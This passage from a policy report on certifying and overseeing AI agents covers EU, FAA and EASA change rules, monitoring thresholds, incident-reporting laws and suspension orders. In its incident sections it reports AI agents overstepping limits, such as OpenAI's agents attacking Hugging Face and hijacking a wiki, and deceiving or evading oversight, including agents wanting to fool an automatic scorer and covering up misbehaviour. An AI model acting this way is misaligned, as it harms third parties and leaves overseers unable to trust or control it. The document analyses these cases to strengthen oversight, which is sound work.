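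The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, it takes over the provider's legal duties. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and wrote into the technical documentation are not substantial.

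This allowance resembles the FDA's plan, but with less outside control. The FDA must approve the plan before the maker can use it. Under the AI Act, providers assess most kinds of high-risk system themselves, including those for hiring, so often only the provider will judge whether it properly foresaw a change.

### Frozen and learning systems in aviation

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* divides AI into two kinds. One kind, "learned" AI, is trained before use and then stays fixed. The FAA expects to approve learned AI much as it approves other aircraft systems. The manufacturer may collect data from flights and train a better version, but each new version needs its own safety assurance, and the FAA acknowledges that this limits how often updates can be released.

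"Learning" AI keeps changing while in use. Nobody can approve each version because there may be a new one every hour, so the manufacturer would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA treats this as a research topic. It warns that such a system could learn inaccurate information and get worse, and suggests that new regulations might require active monitoring or recurrent certification.

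Many agents fall between these categories because their weights are frozen but they have memory. An agent whose memory changes its decisions is in practice a learning system. A certifier could bring it closer to the frozen category by restricting its memory. For example, the shop's agent might store facts about a customer only for use with that customer, and never store anything about the shop's policies.

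European regulators are stricter for now. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation. EASA told the trade publication Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that it currently does not permit continuous learning during operations in certified environments. Training happens offline, updates go through a controlled and documented process, and the operator monitors the system for deviations. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. The proposal leaves generative AI, which most agents run on, for later.

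EASA also limits what even frozen systems may do. In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would at first accept machine learning trained on labelled examples only where a failure could not have catastrophic or hazardous effects. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on guidance for more autonomous systems, including operations with no human user present. Approval of such systems is probably far off. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect any system at its highest level, whose decisions people cannot override, to be approved before 2050.

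Freezing software works in aviation because an airline can fly safely for years with the same version. But an agent that reads websites and emails faces surroundings that change even when its weights stay the same. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, recognises a milder form of this problem and wants systems reassessed periodically, even if nobody has changed them, so that they keep up with operational needs.

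### Six changes to a customer-service agent

A certifier could combine these methods into one rule for the shop's agent. The certificate holder would go through three steps in order and stop at the first that applied.

1. If the change replaces the model, or gives the agent a power or use outside its operating envelope, the agent needs a full reassessment.
2. If the change could alter decisions inside the envelope, the agent needs a targeted retest covering the affected tasks and a random sample of the others. A failed retest leads to a full reassessment.
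3. If neither applies, the holder records the change and takes no further action.

The table applies the rule to one change from each source.

| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's next model replaces the current one | Full reassessment | Most of the old test results concern a different model |
| The shop extends its returns period from 30 to 60 days | Targeted retest | Decisions about returns will change |
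| The agent remembers that a customer prefers email | No action | Only the form of the reply to that customer changes |
| The shop lets the agent change customers' bank details | Full reassessment | The agent gains a new power |
| The parcel carrier renames its delivery statuses | Targeted retest | Refund decisions depend on them |
| Customers start sending photographs as proof of damage | Targeted retest | The earlier tests used only written complaints |

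Some of these results are debatable. If the operating envelope allows only written complaints, the photographs fall outside it and the agent needs a full reassessment. If ordinary software checks the date of purchase and the agent only passes on the answer, the longer returns period may need no retest. The email preference is harmless only if the agent can't apply it to other customers.

The certificate holder also has a reason to record changes as needing no action, because that is cheaper. An outside examiner should therefore re-check a random sample of the changes recorded this way.

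A series of small changes can add up to a large one. If each targeted retest allows the agent's accuracy to fall by up to one percentage point from the previous version, an agent that was right 99% of the time could be down to 89% after ten retests, having passed every one. Each retest should instead compare the agent with the version the examiner originally approved. The FDA has a similar rule for devices approved because they resemble an earlier one. If the earlier device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare its new product with the version from before those changes. A chain of changes can span decades, as in aviation, where the FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967.

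### Review times and release dates

New models are the hardest case because they need the fullest review and arrive often. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 and announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. The table shows how many more versions would come out during a review if releases continued at that pace, though this is only one interval from one developer and others may differ. The table's FDA figures are targets and exclude time spent waiting for the applicant's answers.

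| Review | Length | New versions before it ends |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, the voluntary certificate for agents | 4–8 weeks | 0 |
| FDA, most moderate-risk devices | 90 days | 1 |
| FDA, high-risk devices | 180 days | 2 |
| FAA, changed version of an approved aircraft | 3–5 years | 15–26 |

Only the AIUC-1 review, which takes eight weeks, would finish before the next release, and the certified model would then be the newest for just 13 days. If reviews took 90 days and each started on the release date, a shop would never run the latest version, because it would receive each model 90 days after release and keep it until the next one was certified, when the older model would be 159 days old.

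A five-month-old model may be good enough for answering customers, but staying on it is dangerous if the newer version fixes a safety problem. In the replays described earlier, newer Anthropic models attacked an outside software project far less often than Mythos 5 did. If that improvement carries over to real work, a slow review would have kept certified users on the more dangerous model and left them less safe than customers who ignored certification.

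New versions aren't always safer. GPT-6 Astra did worse than two earlier OpenAI models in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. A rule that allowed every update immediately would have given that model to every certified user.

A certifier could treat urgent fixes differently according to what they change. If a fix only takes something away from the agent, such as access to a faulty tool, the holder could apply it immediately and report it afterwards. Blocking a tool can also cause harm, such as when customers can no longer cancel an order, but the shop can usually restore it within minutes. The FDA similarly does not usually require a new application for a change that only strengthens a device's security. New weights, however, can change everything the agent does, even if the developer made them to fix one flaw. They would still need testing, perhaps starting with a small share of customers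 and with the old version ready to take over.

Retiring old models could also leave a gap in certification. If a developer withdrew a model with 60 days' notice and the review of its successor took 90 days, the shop would have no certified agent for a month. The certifier could require the developer to keep certified versions available until their successors had been reviewed. Developers might resist because running old models takes computing power. An old model with a known flaw also should not stay in service just because a review is late.

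Frequent releases would also strain the supply of examiners. The earlier estimate of one examiner per agent per year assumed that checking all of a year's updates took as much work as the first examination. One release every 69 days means about five new versions a year. If each needed a full examination, every agent would require three examiners, and 1,000 agents would require 3,000.

Examiners could avoid most of this work by testing each new model once for the behaviour that matters in every job and applying the results to all agents built on it. The shop's supplier would then need to retest only what is particular to its agent, such as how it handles refunds and complaints. If examiners had access to the model 30 days before its release, as Hassabis proposed for his standards body, a 90-day review would delay customers by 60 days.

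### Continuous certification

Under continuous certification, an agent would stay approved as long as records of its work showed that it still met the requirements. The FAA has moved towards this by suggesting active monitoring for learning systems. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, recommends asking applicants how they will detect performance degradation, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

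For the shop's agent, the certificate holder would have to monitor at least four things:

- whether the agent's fingerprint still matches the certified one;
- how often the agent tries to do something that its permissions block;
- how many of its decisions turn out to be wrong;
- whether the requests it receives still resemble those in the tests.

The first two take little work because software can record them automatically. Finding wrong decisions takes much more. A customer who is refused a refund may complain, but one who receives $80 by mistake probably won't, so an employee has to review the refunds. If the agent issues 50 a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes 50 hours a month.

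The shop holds most of this information, while the certificate holder and the model's developer may see little of it. Passing everything to an examiner would expose customers' addresses and complaints, as well as business secrets. The fingerprint and the monthly totals contain no personal data, so they could go to the examiner automatically. For the rest, the examiner could receive a random sample of cases with the names removed. The examiner must choose the sample, because PIP's auditors saw only what the company had prepared for them.

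The certificate also needs a rule for when approval reopens. A fingerprint that doesn't match should reopen it immediately, because the agent is no longer the certified one. Errors are harder to judge, since even an acceptable agent makes some. Suppose the certificate allows one wrong refund in 1,000. An agent exactly at that limit, handling 1,500 refunds a month, would make 1.5 errors a month on average, but in some months it would make three or four by chance. The table shows how likely each of two possible error thresholds is to reopen approval in a given month, assuming the shop finds every error and the errors are independent.

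| True error rate | Reopen at 3 errors | Reopen at 5 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, as approved | 19% | 2% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 58% | 18% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 98% | 87% |

The lower threshold would needlessly put an acceptable agent under review about twice a year. The higher one would usually miss a doubling of the error rate in any given month. A compromise might be a targeted retest at three errors and a full reassessment at five. Checking only 300 refunds would reduce the shop's work by 40 hours a month, but neither threshold would then work well. Even an agent with five times the permitted error rate would produce only 1.5 detected errors on average.

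The pace of releases also limits this method. In 69 days the agent would issue 3,450 refunds. If all of them were correct, the shop could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the error rate was below about one in 1,150. So the shop could confirm through monitoring that a model met the limit of one in 1,000 only shortly before its successor arrived. Combining results from many shops would be faster, provided they used the agent in much the same way.

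Continuous certification is a good way to notice changes at outside services and among users, which examiners cannot anticipate, but it is a poor substitute for examining a new model before its release. It suits an agent that handles refunds, because the shop can correct a few errors cheaply. For an agent that sets drug doses, one serious error, rather than five, should be enough to reopen approval.

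## Reporting, investigating and suspending after approval

When a shop's monitoring finds five wrong refunds in a month, other shops benefit only if somebody warns them that their copies of the agent may have the same fault. In aviation, different organisations divide the work of collecting such warnings, finding causes, ordering repairs and grounding aircraft.

### How aviation learns from its failures

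On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which started in 1976, collects reports of near misses of this kind. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names and passes on the warnings. NASA runs the system because the FAA can fine people and suspend their licences. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how common a problem is, but one good report may be enough to get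 a misleading chart corrected.

Airlines must report accidents immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, but it cannot fine anyone or change a rule. It lets the manufacturer and the airline send engineers to help, but not lawyers or insurers. Parties to a lawsuit over damages cannot use its reports as evidence, which gives those engineers less reason to hide a mistake. The FAA then decides whether to turn the NTSB's recommendations into binding orders, such as airworthiness directives. Because the two agencies are separate, the NTSB can criticise the FAA for approving a bad design.

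AI has only parts of such a system. The EU's AI Office runs an anonymous channel where people who work with a model provider can report harmful practices, according to Pimlico's *EU AI Office opens anonymous reporting channel for AI Act breaches* (2026). The European Commission tells companies on its serious incident form that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary, confidential US hub modelled partly on the FAA's and FDA's systems. An engineer who gave an agent too much access and noticed in time still has little reason to tell anyone outside the company. Such near misses are probably far more common than disasters, so certifiers could learn a lot from them.

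### The suspension of Cruise's permits

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The next day, Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued its permits. According to the DMV, Cruise showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise concluded that a bad connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end, and that Cruise employees who knew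 about the dragging had not pointed it out.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for carrying the public and for testing without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board and so gather evidence for getting the permits back. The company stopped driverless operations across the country two days after the suspension, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change their software.

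Cruise repaired its software in weeks but was still dealing with the consequences of its incomplete disclosure more than a year later. The federal road safety regulator fined the company $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month, citing cost and competition.

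Those fines were small for a company that had been spending billions of dollars. The suspension hurt Cruise much more, and the DMV could order it 11 days after seeing the full video because Cruise needed a permit to operate. Most AI agents need no permit, so a regulator that caught a developer leaving out the worst part of an incident could usually threaten only a fine.

### What AI developers have to report

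In July 2025 only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since passed reporting laws. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. The laws cover frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer whose model reached the same abilities with less computing would not have to report incidents under them.

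All three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) list four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws reserve this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
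- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act calls a malfunction a "serious incident" if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and Article 73 requires the same of providers of high-risk systems such as hiring software. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) treats the two duties separately.

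| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency services office | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the financial services department | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
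| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the emergency management agency and attorney general | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | As for Article 55 |

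All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York penalties come from BillTrack50, the Illinois figure from Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI*, and the EU fines from Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*. Freshfields sets out the deadlines under Article 73, but these will probably matter little until the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. Article 55 doesn't specify deadlines, but a voluntary code of practice does, giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

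The state laws require very little detail in incident reports. In Illinois, a developer has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and Illinois will not publish its first anonymised summary until January 2029. A hospital that runs the model involved in an incident might therefore hear nothing about it for years, whereas an airworthiness directive reaches every airline with the affected aircraft.

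The duties also fall on the wrong company for many agent failures. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, the model came from one company and the agent from another. The state laws put no duty on a company that builds an agent on someone else's model, or on a business that runs one. A certification law could cover both the builder and the business by making reporting a condition of the certificate.

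### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the state definition to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Only California's law was in force then, but the result would be the same in the other two states. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth kind has several conditions, all of which must hold.

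One condition is that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this could be argued in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The case is stronger now, because METR and Redwood Research found in August that the agents had wanted to learn how to deceive the automatic scorer. Another condition is that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This is probably met, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.

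The last condition, that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. The incident arguably did so, because the laws' list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and Hugging Face said an agent had carried out this one from start to finish. But Arnold and Llerena consider an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries far less serious than one that harms more than 50 people. A cautious company would report the incident anyway, but a company that preferred not to would have a respectable legal argument.

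They also object to the structure of the definition, because the developer has to decide before reporting whether an agent deceived it or has become more dangerous, which investigators would try to find out after reading the report. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or expose failures of safety and security.

A wider definition would bring more reports. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as The Decoder reports. A small office could read even ten times as many reports from those four companies, but reports from every business with a certified agent could be too many for it. The FDA receives more than two million reports about medical devices a year. The EU's AI Office has just over 140 employees,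 including more than 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Businesses could report routine failures as monthly totals and file individual reports only for failures that caused injury or crossed a permission limit.

European lawyers disagree about whether the same attack was a "serious incident" under the AI Act. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably does not cover it, because the attack caused none of the listed harms. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the attack, but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

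### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which has been able to demand information and impose fines under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October. The requests concern security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen.

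The Commission has not formally opened an investigation, although many press reports use that word. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. The sources suggest the Commission could still treat the escapes as failures to assess risk properly.

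Two other cases show how much the EU depends on a developer's own judgement. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and filled it with about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks. It filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In a separate incident involving the software package service RubyGems, the AI Office knew what had happened but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The requirement to report "without undue delay" is hard to enforce if nobody has settled which incidents must be reported.

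### What an investigator needs

Suppose a nurse notices that an agent has entered a dose ten times too high. The agent may have misread the old record, the record may have been wrong, the tool that converts units may have failed, or a doctor may have changed the figure afterwards. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists three things that help tell these causes apart: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools.

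The logs should contain what the agent read, every command it gave, the replies it received and any human approval. They also have to last long enough for investigators to use them. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, investigators found that the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, had recorded over the event. The AI Act requires providers to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Anthropic began searching for past intrusions in late July 2026 and eventually found one from January. A company that deleted its logs after six months might no longer have had the evidence.

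An agent may also tamper with the evidence. In October, METR warned that AI systems had begun to cover up misbehaviour and recommended protecting the tools that record these systems' actions as critical security infrastructure. At a minimum, an agent should not have permission to edit or delete its own logs.

Investigators need the exact version too, to repeat the situation and see whether the agent makes the mistake again. They need its model, instructions and stored memory, and, if the product switches between models, a record of which one handled each request. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. A developer that wants to repair a fault quickly can comply by saving a complete copy first.

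When an agent uses a person's account, investigators can't tell which of them took each action. If an agent used a nurse's account, for example, the hospital's log would show only her name. Each agent should therefore have its own account. An agent could also carry a signed identifier, like an aircraft's registration number, so that an outside website can trace it to the company responsible. An agent that is breaking in may not show its identifier, so the developer's logs would remain the best evidence.

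This information is useful only if investigators have a right to see it. Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that developers log all cases of serious misbehaviour and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst cases. The researchers would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's remedy addresses it. METR asks that the researchers be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so the basic facts could be published first, after a shorter one.

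METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this. Three investigators worked at the company for six days in total, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research's report of the same title says that the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. The investigators could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI could also remove passages from the report, which led one critic on the forum LessWrong to deny that it was independent. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

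They still corrected the public account of why the agents attacked, so even limited access was useful. But that access depended on OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams reports that Arnold and Llerena called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR. An agency like the NTSB would fit that description. It would also need to be separate from the certifier, as the NTSB is, because an investigator that had approved the agent would have a reason to blame the customer's settings.

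### Grounding an agent

The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases, although it prefers to start with informal talks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The three US states rely mainly on fines. A bill in Congress, described in *AI models are escaping their cages* from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would require developers to keep the ability to shut their models down. A certifier could more simply suspend the certificate, but it would first have to decide how much to stop.

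Grounding an aircraft is expensive but usually safe, because the passengers stay on the ground. Suspending an agent can be less safe, because its work may still have to be done. Suppose hospital staff make a serious mistake in one medication order in 1,000 and an agent in one in 10,000, until an update raises the agent's rate to one in 2,000. The agent now makes mistakes five times as often as before, but still half as often as the staff. Suspending it would double the number of mistakes, even if the hospital still had enough people to do the work. It would be better to require a return to the previous version.

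| Order | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool or permission | The agent can no longer make payments | The fault may affect other work too |
| Require human approval | An employee confirms each payment | Busy employees may approve without reading |
| Return to an earlier version | Hospitals undo the latest update | The old version may have flaws of its own |
| Forbid one use | No work on medication lists | The developer may not know who uses it for what |
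| Suspend the model everywhere | All agents built on it stop | Every user loses the service at once |

The choice depends on how much the regulator knows about the cause. Imagine a model that runs agents at 5,000 firms, 200 of which let it pay bills. An update makes it misread bank details. Suspending the model would cost each firm $500 a day in delayed work, or $2.5 million altogether. Blocking payments would cost only the 200 firms that amount, or $100,000. But the update may also have damaged the agents' other work, in which case the remaining 4,800 firms would lose $1,000 a day each, or $4.8 million. If p is the probability of this, the two orders cost the same (in millions of dollars) when

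0.1 + 4.8p = 2.5,

which gives p = 0.5. The regulator should block only payments if it thinks wider damage less likely than not. If the possible loss were ten times as large, it should suspend the whole model at anything above 5%. Since investigators learn most in the first few days, a regulator could begin with a broad order and narrow it as they rule out causes.

Narrow suspension orders work only if the switches needed to carry them out already exist. A certifier could require a separate switch for each tool and a test that the switches work. It could also require businesses that depend on an agent to show that they can manage without it for a day, as hospitals do when they practise for computer failures.

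Lifting a suspension may matter less for agents than for aircraft. The FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed MCAS and the FAA had approved new pilot training. A developer that releases a new model every few months would probably abandon the suspended one, but its successor might have the same fault. The certifier should therefore carry any unresolved findings over to the successor's examination.

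Some developers publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. A host such as Hugging Face can remove the files, but existing copies keep working on private computers without any connection to the developer. A regulator could still order certified businesses, such as hospitals or shops, to stop using the model, and banks could refuse payments from agents whose certificate the regulator has suspended. Neither measure would stop a thief, who doesn't need a certificate to run the model. Most of the control over agents built on published weights therefore has to come from the businesses that run them and the systems they try to enter.

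## Legal and commercial routes to compulsory certification by 2028

Suspending an AI agent's certificate has little effect if the owner can keep operating the agent without one. A law could make certificates necessary by banning uncertified agents, and insurers or large customers could do the same by refusing to insure or buy them. The US government has already forced AI models off the market without a certification law.

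### What the US government already does

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 keeps federal oversight of frontier models voluntary but creates a classified government assessment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

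The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same charge in its title. The charge is largely fair, because a developer that skips the voluntary assessment now has reason to fear losing its product. But the system lacks most of what makes a certificate useful. The administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August and did not publish it, so developers don't know what requirements to prepare for. Buyers also receive no statement of what the government tested.

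On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document whose four layers of checks include external evaluators and independent board-level supervision. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

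The White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). "SI" presumably stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new official term for AI. If auditors are at work by January, a later certification law could take effect sooner, since new laws have applied soonest where somebody was already able to administer them. But if each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that produced so many false pollution readings in Gujarat.

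### Four bills on frontier models

Several members of Congress want to replace these arrangements with a law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Mark Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act both date from July. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, but the table uses the July version.

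| Bill | What it covers | Who examines | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Advanced AI models | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI | Frontier models, including those a developer uses only internally | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and a block by the Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for the biggest spenders | Licensed independent verification organisations | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk |
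| Warner's bill | Models or combined systems that could seriously threaten security or public health | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Fines for releasing a model without first giving the NSA access |

MONITOR is the closest to compulsory certification, because a developer would need approval based on an outside examination before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the administration already does. It would also give developers a procedure set out in law, which they now lack.

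Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three newest proposals because government staff would do the testing themselves. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. The sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Because Maloy is a Republican, SAFE AI was the only one of the three with formal support from both parties in early December.

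FRONTIER works more through disclosure. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A company that also has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
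- With revenues above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, it must also keep a verification organisation on hand to assess it continuously.

The verification organisation judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill sets no threshold for this judgment, and two honest examiners could easily disagree. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, after which the Secretary needs a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, and violations cost up to $10 million a day.

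The July bill gives these powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce but barely provides for an office to exercise them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that an earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year and special salaries for technical experts. If the new office could not hire people who understood the evidence, the verification organisations would in practice supervise themselves.

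The simplest bill is U.S. Senator Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which would require a developer to give the NSA a model's weights and supporting software 21 days before release. A developer that failed to do so would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. Developers would not have to follow the NSA's advice after testing, so once the 21 days were over, they could release a model that had done badly.

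### Whether the bills reach deployed agents

All four bills focus on the model. FRONTIER would not apply to an agent that pays a company's invoices if the agent ran on a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If it ran on a frontier model, the examiner would still not know that the company had connected the agent to a mailbox and a payments database.

SAFE AI goes further than the others in two ways. It would require tests before a developer uses a model internally, which matters because unreleased research models were involved in some of the worst incidents of 2026. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Victims could then seek compensation regardless of which tools the agent had used, but only after the harm had occurred.

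Warner's definition includes a "system combining multiple artificial intelligence models", which could cover a group of agents working together. His bill would also let electricity companies and other operators of critical infrastructure test, before release, how a model affects their own systems. Of the four, his bill comes closest to examining an agent in the setting where it would be used, but the operators' tests would not decide whether the developer could sell the model.

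The states may be a better route to certification for agents in everyday use. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own duties for developers on catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, but it left them free to regulate businesses that deploy or use AI and to set rules for their own purchases. A state could therefore have required its hospitals to use only certified agents. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three newest proposals overrides stronger state laws, so states would have even more freedom under them. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on frontier developers, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, though none of these laws covers agent certification.

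### Dates already fixed in Europe

The EU's AI Act already requires assessments, whether or not an accident occurs. After the postponement of July 2026, the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts, apply from 2 August 2028. Both dates could move again if the technical standards are late.

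Most providers of high-risk AI systems assess their own, so outside examiners will see few of them. An agent that answers suppliers and changes their bank details is not in a high-risk category, so it needs no assessment. The main exception to self-assessment is medicine, where the EU's separate rules for medical devices already require a notified body to certify most software that informs treatment decisions.

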